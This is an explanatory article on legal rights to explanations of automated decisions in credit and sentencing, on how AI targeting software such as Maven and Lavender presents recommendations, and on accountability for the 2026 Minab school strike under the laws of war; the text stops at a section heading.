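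Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

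The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has closed much of a gap in these rights, which seem to disappear when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. According to the law firm William Fry, she asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its methods only in broad terms.

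The bank made the loan decision using a score that SCHUFA had calculated. TLT's *SCHUFA case*, another law firm's summary, explains that the CJEU still treated the scoring itself as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the result. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the loan decision.

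MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA had met its conditions. The score's role can be hard to establish. A bank could refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores because its officers follow the score automatically, or because they read every file and usually agree with the score.

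### What counts as a sufficient explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what "meaningful information" has to include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. When CK asked for the reasons, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

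An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
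- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The four items would reveal everything about the three-term credit score, but nobody could read the formula for a network with millions of parameters.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. Companies must give the explanation even when their calculations are complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

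Such a statement is a counterfactual, which a lender can produce even for a neural network by rerunning the network with different inputs. The Vienna court had also asked whether a company must disclose how much each input influenced the score (the feature weighting). The CJEU's answer does not require this, but people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and what principles it applied.

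The explanation must still be true. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a different profile from the one it sent to CK, it had to explain how it arrived at the one it used. CK also had a right to understand the difference between the two results.

Companies also cannot refuse access outright by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so a judge might see the expert's list of comparison scores without CK being allowed to see it.

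### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, people can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, rather than on the developer. A bank might explain that a low score leads to a refusal unless an officer finds strong reasons to approve the loan, which would describe the system's role but not how it weighed the evidence.

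The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. A network that reads X-rays usually counts as high-risk under a separate rule for medical devices, so a patient normally can't use Article 86 to ask why it missed a tumour.

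Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This did not delay Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because the amended text of *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III.

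Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and developers' duty to give users the information they need to explain a system. The European Union also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly after it. On this wording, a bank that keeps an old model unchanged may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although its applicants would still have GDPR rights. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

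The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers people scored by a bank's software, therefore does not extend to people whom an army's software ranks as targets.

### The specific reasons rule in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule's text as quoted on a banking forum (*Reg B adverse action*).

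The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may simply state "length of residence", for example. An applicant may therefore learn that income led to the refusal without learning what income would have been enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help.

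Lenders have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other compares them with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose the lender with the three-term credit score approves anyone who scores at least 17. The applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and two years' employment scores 1. The average applicant has the values (5, 2, 6), and the average borderline approved applicant has (8, 1.5, 6). Multiplying these values by 2, −3 and 1 gives the points for each factor:

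| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 8 | −9 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all applicants | 10 | −6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 2 | 3 | **4** | 9 |
| Average of borderline approved applicants | 16 | −4.5 | 6 | 17.5 |
| Shortfall against borderline approved applicants | **8** | 4.5 | 4 | 16.5 |

The main reason for the refusal is years employed if the applicant is compared with the average for all applicants, but income if the comparison is with the average for applicants who were barely approved. Switching between the two reverses the order of the three reasons, and the CFPB commentary allows both. A letter that named all three factors without ranking them would not show this difference. But if a model uses dozens of factors and the lender names only four, the choice of average can determine whether the letter mentions income.

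The applicant needs 16 more points to pass. Eight more units of income or 16 more years of employment would be enough, while paying off the whole debt would add only 9 points. "Income" is therefore the more useful reason for someone who plans to apply again, but the lender may lawfully put years employed first. A counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested would show what was needed, for example that an income of 9 and a debt of 1 would have been just enough, since 18 − 3 + 2 = 17.

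Both of the commentary's methods require a separate score for each factor. The three-term formula provides these scores, but a neural network may output only the total. A lender can instead use an attribution method such as SHAP, with one of the two groups as the baseline. For the three-term formula, SHAP would reproduce the shortfalls exactly, with their signs reversed. The commentary also accepts methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. For such a network, however, the lender has no factor scores for that comparison.

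### The withdrawn circulars

*Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of two CFPB circulars on complex models, states that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A note adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate the explanations' accuracy. Attribution methods often fail tests of faithfulness, so a lender using one, such as SHAP, would have to check its explanations against the model's behaviour to meet this standard.

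The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) tells lenders not to tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is missing. If a model refuses people because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it affects future earnings. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the lender cut someone's credit limit because of the type of shop they used. The circular forbids explanations that are, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, plausible but unfaithful.

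The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was scaling back its own enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars were never binding and the Act and Regulation B remain in force. The rule against ticking the closest reason comes from Regulation B's notes on the sample forms, and the accuracy requirement comes from the official commentary. Lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit warning about opaque models and post-hoc explanations, but neither is exempt from the law. State authorities and other federal regulators can also enforce parts of the law.

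A newer rule limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. An applicant who learns that their postcode led to a refusal can no longer use that test to challenge the refusal by showing that postcodes disadvantage one ethnic group.

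### A secret risk score in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a score whose weighting was secret. Eric Loomis had been sentenced to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The sentencing judge had received a report with scores from the COMPAS software, which rated Loomis as a high risk for reoffending. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the software weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity.

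The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges that the weighting is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

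COMPAS was opaque in this case because of secrecy, which disclosure could have ended. Had this been an EU credit dispute, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would have required the developer to show the relevant information to an authority or a court. The sentencing judge had also stated that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which amounts to reporting that he gave it no weight. An investigator could test such a claim about a model by removing the input and running the model again, but nobody can repeat the sentencing with a judge who has never seen the score.

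### Correcting the data and proving the cause

These laws are most useful for catching errors in the data. An applicant who obtains their file can spot a loan entered twice, even if the lender's explanation is not faithful. A stated reason also gives the applicant something specific to contest. If a lender cites years employed, the applicant, a regulator or a court can check that claim against the records.

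But the applicant receives no proof that the stated reason caused the refusal. The refusal letter looks the same whether the lender checked the reason by rerunning the model or copied it from an unreliable attribution. CK had grounds for suspicion because the agency had sent a score that contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that was consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

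A data protection authority can investigate further, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs from a company. If the lender has kept the version of the model that made the decision, the authority could have it rerun with different inputs. For the refused applicant, raising years employed from 2 to the average of 6 would raise the score from 1 to 5. Raising income from 4 to the borderline average of 8 would instead raise the score to 9. Both scores are far below the pass mark of 17, so the applicant would still have been refused if either "principal reason" had been raised to the average used to identify it.

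## What do AI targeting systems show the people who approve strikes?

Only the analysts and officers who handle a targeting recommendation can question it before the strike, and they depend on what their screens show them. Armed forces keep most details of those screens secret. The public evidence comes from official demonstrations, the companies that make the software, and officials who mostly speak anonymously.

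### From sensor data to approval

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, and the data company Palantir now supplies it. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

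Suppose a satellite photographs what may be a missile launcher. Its route to approval looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | Part played by a learned model | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Puts images, radar and other data on one map | None needed | Layers to switch on and off |
| Detection | Marks possible objects in the images | Classifies | A box around the object |
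| Background | Scans documents about the place | Summarises | A summary |
| Nomination | Suggests targets and helps to set priorities | May rank | A proposed target |
| Planning | Suggests munitions and courses of action | Unclear | A set of options |
| Approval | Passes the decision on | None needed | A choice to approve or reject |

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes language models such as Anthropic's Claude scanning and summarising documents for Maven. Albergotti does not say whether a learned model or a fixed rule ranks the suggested targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US officials have said that Maven helped to identify top-priority targets in the 2026 war against Iran and to choose the weapons.

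Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile account, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating the screens. The official selects different types of data on a map, then moves a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The target then goes to a screen that generates courses of action. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 article for Bloomberg, reports that yellow boxes mark potential targets, while blue ones mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike.

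A box drawn on an image shows the officer what the classifier concluded but not why, though the officer can at least look at the image. A summary is harder to check, because only someone who reads the original documents will notice what the model left out. A ranking is harder still, because checking it means comparing the target with others further down the list.

Maven's classifier identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better, but because accuracy can vary this much, an officer needs to know how the classifier performs in the current conditions. The box it draws around a shape looks the same in fog as in clear weather unless the screen also shows how reliable the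 classifier is in fog.

Manson quotes an army targeting officer who could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." In 45 seconds, an officer may be able to confirm that a box surrounds a launcher, but not to read the documents behind a summary.

Software can also shorten the last step before a strike. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* draws on May 2026 conversations with Palantir representatives, who described a setup in which a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information through a phone or tablet link. The soldier still makes the formal decision but sees only what fits on the device.

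More information about what these systems show is now public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on video demonstrations and newly available unclassified material, though it notes that few outsiders are familiar with how the system works. Outsiders still don't have current accuracy figures, a list of the inputs behind a suggested target, or a clear account of whether the system displays any attribution beside the suggestion.

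### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's armed forces have used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and one called Lavender to rate people. The military described Gospel on its website in November 2023 as a tool that gives analysts recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system now produced 100 a day.

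Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call based on the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender learned from data on known militants, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

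The training labels were doubtful. One officer said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained on such labels could give an ambulance driver a high rating while working as designed. A faithful attribution would show that the driver's phone contacts raised the rating, but not that the developers had mislabelled other people with similar contacts.

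The military began relying on Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that about 10% were wrongly marked. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would be wrongly marked. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check catches a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. Abraham's sources said they did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

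The Israeli military disputes this. It told the *Guardian* in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target. Both sides could be describing the same software, since they disagree partly about whether the rating counts as an identification. But they contradict each other on how carefully people checked the ratings, and Israel has not released records that would show which account is right.

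### What armed forces have promised

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under one of them, "traceable", the relevant personnel should possess "an appropriate understanding of the technology", and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive governs weapons, so planning software such as Maven seems to fall outside its main rules, even when an approval on the screen goes straight to a weapon.

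US policy in 2026 has put more emphasis on speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In it, he also directed the department to write contracts that allow any lawful use of a model. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over the company's limits on military use. By September, officials planned to move all classified AI work to other companies' models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The contract terms define how the military may use a model but add no requirement to explain its output.

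The department also has few staff to hold it to its principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In November, after President Trump had the Pentagon's main AI organisation renamed, experts asked it to resume publishing the kind of information its predecessor had supplied (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

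NATO's 2021 AI strategy went further in its wording. It made "explainability and traceability" one of six principles and said that applications would be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The 2024 revision kept the principles but focused on applying them, including through shared arrangements for testing, evaluating and validating systems. This shift makes sense if explanations are unreliable, because a test can measure how often a classifier is wrong without showing how it works.

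All these promises concern a system in general. An armed force could keep them by training operators, documenting the system well and testing the software, and still not tell an officer why the system made a particular recommendation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) states that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions struck it.

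The death tolls also differ:

| Source of the count | Reported by | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, final count | Crust News | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars, a London research group | Associated Press | 157 to 168, with 157 identified, 123 of them children |
| Iranian officials | Reuters, in May | More than 175 children and teachers |
| Iranian state media | CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |

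The Reuters figure comes from Stewart and Zengerle (2026), and the last row comes from a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The Associated Press reports that state media put the total killed at 168, so the last row may count the adults twice. Airwars's figure is the best supported because it matched names to most of the dead, but Iran kept foreign journalists away and shut down the internet.

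The school building was once part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base next door. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, and that those were lawful targets. From above, the school had looked separate from the base for years. Amnesty International (2026) compared satellite images from October 2013 and October 2016. The later image shows new walls separating two buildings from the compound, three new gated entrances, and two guard posts removed. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

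At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database. On the day of the strike, the database still listed the school as part of the Guard's compound.

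The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies. The failure in Minab therefore had causes much older than the military's use of language models.

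Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The *New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the walls, gates and play area were already there. A reviewer could have seen signs of a school in those images, but Albergotti's sources say there would have been little reason to doubt the listing without comparing images from different years.

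Other safeguards could have caught the error. The Pentagon keeps a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. The office stopped updating it when Hegseth shrank the office. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

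The most serious allegation is that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strikes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources in a CNN report, who considered it a direct cause of the school strike. If the sources are right, the officers did not need an explanation of any software to know that some of its data might be false.

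### The unpublished inquiry

US military investigators quickly reached a preliminary view that the United States was responsible for the school strike and had used outdated targeting data, according to a *New York Times* report of 11 March cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* states that an independent investigation began the same month and that investigators interviewed service members involved.

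In April its findings reached US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official told CNN that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved many layers. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was complex and nearly finished. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had never ordered the usual intelligence review. One official said Central Command had "locked down the investigation", according to Crust News.

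Lawmakers from both parties have asked for more information. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports one such demand in July. Common Dreams describes a letter from 25 Democratic senators asking for the investigation's results and a plan of "specific corrective actions". Hegseth said only that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

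In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US State Department dismissed the finding as not credible. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

News coverage up to late November gives no sign that the report has come out since, so everything known about the inquiry's conclusions comes from leaks, which nobody outside government can compare with the text. On 22 November, PressTV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), an account from Iranian state media, reported that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in those countries.

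### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

Albergotti's sources in March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed people. They said the Guard's complex was a deliberate target, meaning that planners had chosen it in advance, and that it probably came from a list that the military had compiled over decades and that lawyers reviewed. They said AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, and the complex was neither. Human reviewers would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike, and could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images if they had noticed anything odd.

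In September, Bloomberg's sources gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described to Bloomberg outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Crust News's summary of Bloomberg's October story also lists overreliance on AI among the unpublished report's findings.

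The later sources are more reliable on what the inquiry concluded, because they knew its findings and spoke after most of the investigation was done. But "overreliance" could mean several things. Planners may have assumed that Maven had already checked the record, or the software may have produced more targets than reviewers had time to check. Neither would mean that a model classified an image of a school as a barracks.

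The two accounts are therefore at least partly compatible. People left a false entry in the database, and fast software may have carried it to the approval screen with less scrutiny than a slower process would have allowed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

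Reports also disagree about Claude's role. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents and adds that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder, citing earlier reporting, states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be true, since suggesting a target is different from deciding on it, but it is a much larger role than summarising documents. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran accused the United States in November of using Maven and Claude in its operations. Iran is a party to the war, and its accusation does not establish what either system did. None of these accounts establishes that Claude suggested the school.

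Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Even an internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction by announcing an initiative on AI agents.

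This would work only if the software searches sources beyond the official record. A language model asked to summarise the database entry would have repeated that the building was military. The 2019 note was in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, so even a better model would not have found it without access to that tool.

### What a faithful attribution would have shown

A simple example shows how far an explanation could have helped. Suppose a program gives each site a score from three database fields:

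T = 4 × listed as military + 2 × next to a Guard base − 10 × listed as a school

Each field is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the baseline is a site with three zeros. The formula is invented, and nobody has shown that a program of this kind scored the school. For Minab it would have given:

| Field | Value in the database | Contribution | True value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as military | 1 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
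| Next to a Guard base | 1 | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Listed as a school | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Score | | **6** | | **−8** |

The contributions in the third column are a completely faithful explanation of the score. The officer can see from them that the military listing counted most, and so which entry to check, but not that the entry is false. A real barracks next to a Guard base would have the same three values, score and explanation. The officer could tell the two apart only by checking recent images or a map of the site.

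The zero for "listed as a school" is also easy to overlook. It is correct, since the program received no information that the building was a school. The analyst's 2019 note was not among the inputs, so it could not appear in any attribution.

A counterfactual would have been more pointed, because it would have shown that changing only the last field from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 6 to −4. An officer who saw this would know that the strike depended on the building not being a school, and might ask who had last confirmed that it wasn't one. But no one needed software to learn this, since Albergotti's sources say that the military would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school.

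Explanations could help more when the error is in the model rather than the data. If a network had classified a recent image of the building as a barracks, a faithful heatmap might have highlighted the play area, and an officer might have recognised the mistake at once. No public account describes such an error in Minab.

Attributions could also help reviewers decide which targets to check first. At 80 targets an hour, one officer would get through 1,000 in 12.5 hours. Checking recent images of every target for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 14 people working 12-hour shifts. If attributions showed that 50 of the targets depended on a single database field that nobody had confirmed for five years, one person could check those first in less than nine hours. To find them, the software would need a reliable record of when someone last verified each field. For that record to be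 reliable, a review that left the old classification in place, as several did in Minab, could count as verification only if the reviewer had looked for signs of a school.

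## Who answers for a lethal error if nobody can say why the system made it?

The Minab strike has at least one identifiable cause, an old database entry that nobody corrected. Investigators of another strike might not find one. Suppose a decision-support program identifies a warehouse as an ammunition store and recommends striking it. A colonel looks at a satellite image for two minutes and approves the strike. The missile kills 12 workers, and the building held only flour. The database was correct and the program ran as designed. In testing, 95 of every 100 buildings it recommended were real military targets, but nobody can say why its network picked this one.

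### What the laws of war ask a commander to know

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, contain three main rules on attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding custom.

- **Distinction.** Commanders may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. The colonel needs good grounds to believe that the warehouse is military.
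- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The colonel needs to know roughly who is in and near the building, and what destroying it would achieve.
- **Precautions in attack.** Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The colonel needs to know what nobody has checked yet.

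Lawyers apply these rules based on the information reasonably available at the time, so the 12 deaths don't prove that the colonel broke any of them.

Sullivan argues in the essay for the Lieber Institute that an opaque recommendation makes all three judgements harder. AI shows the most promise for distinction, because it can find patterns in more data than a person can. But civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and international law doesn't define direct participation. A US naval handbook calls for combatants to make an "honest determination" based on the available facts. Sullivan doubts that commanders can do this if they don't know which facts produced the recommendation.

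Proportionality involves weighing two different things, expected harm and expected military advantage, and Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. Suppose a program scores each strike by subtracting the harm from the advantage. A strike with an advantage of 9 and a harm of 1 scores 8, and so does one with an advantage of 20 and a harm of 12. A commander who sees only the score can't tell that the second strike is expected to do 12 times as much harm, and has lost control of the judgement that the law requires.

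On precautions, Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to select it and how the system weighed that information. Conditions also change. If the network picked the warehouse because of army lorries outside, the colonel should reconsider once they drive away, but only someone who knows the lorries were the reason would think to do so.

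The argument is strongest when the recommendation is the only evidence. If drone footage shows soldiers unloading shells, the colonel can verify the target without knowing how the network weighed the evidence. Commanders also act on the judgement of analysts whose minds they can't inspect, although they can ask an analyst where a claim came from. The law requires grounds for believing that the building is a military target, and an explanation of the network is only one way to get them.

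The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-support software. People may use such software, but they must make the legal judgements themselves and can't transfer responsibility to it. The organisation doubts that a commander could lawfully classify a target by relying on a single program's output. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge outputs, compare them with another source, and have time to think. The colonel was close to the situation that Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report, warns about, in which software merges many steps into one output and the user's only decision may be whether to trust it.

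### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A commander can break the laws of war without committing a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US military investigators found that some of those involved had violated the laws of war, but concluded that this wasn't a war crime because nobody had known the target was a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

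The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a similarly high bar. Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, and so is launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. In general, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The colonel meant to destroy ammunition, so would probably be acquitted.

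Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, should be enough for a war crime conviction. Additional Protocol I covers certain attacks committed "wilfully". In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word includes recklessness. ICC judges in the *Bemba* case (2009) read the Rome Statute's general rule as excluding recklessness. Carelessness isn't enough under either approach.

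The system's opacity makes knowledge harder to prove, because the recommendation gave the colonel a reason to think the warehouse was military and no hint of a mistake. But opacity can help prove recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel knew they couldn't assess the recommendation and took an unjustified risk by acting on it without another check. Accepting a 5% chance of error might be justifiable if shells from the area were killing the colonel's troops, but much harder to justify if a drone could have inspected the yard within ten minutes.

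If the army strikes 200 buildings on the program's recommendation, about 10 strikes will be mistaken. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The general who adopted the program can therefore be almost certain that some of the targets aren't military, even though each colonel can believe that their own target probably is. A prosecutor would still struggle to call this intent, since a general could make the same prediction about any long bombing campaign.

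### Commanders, states and manufacturers

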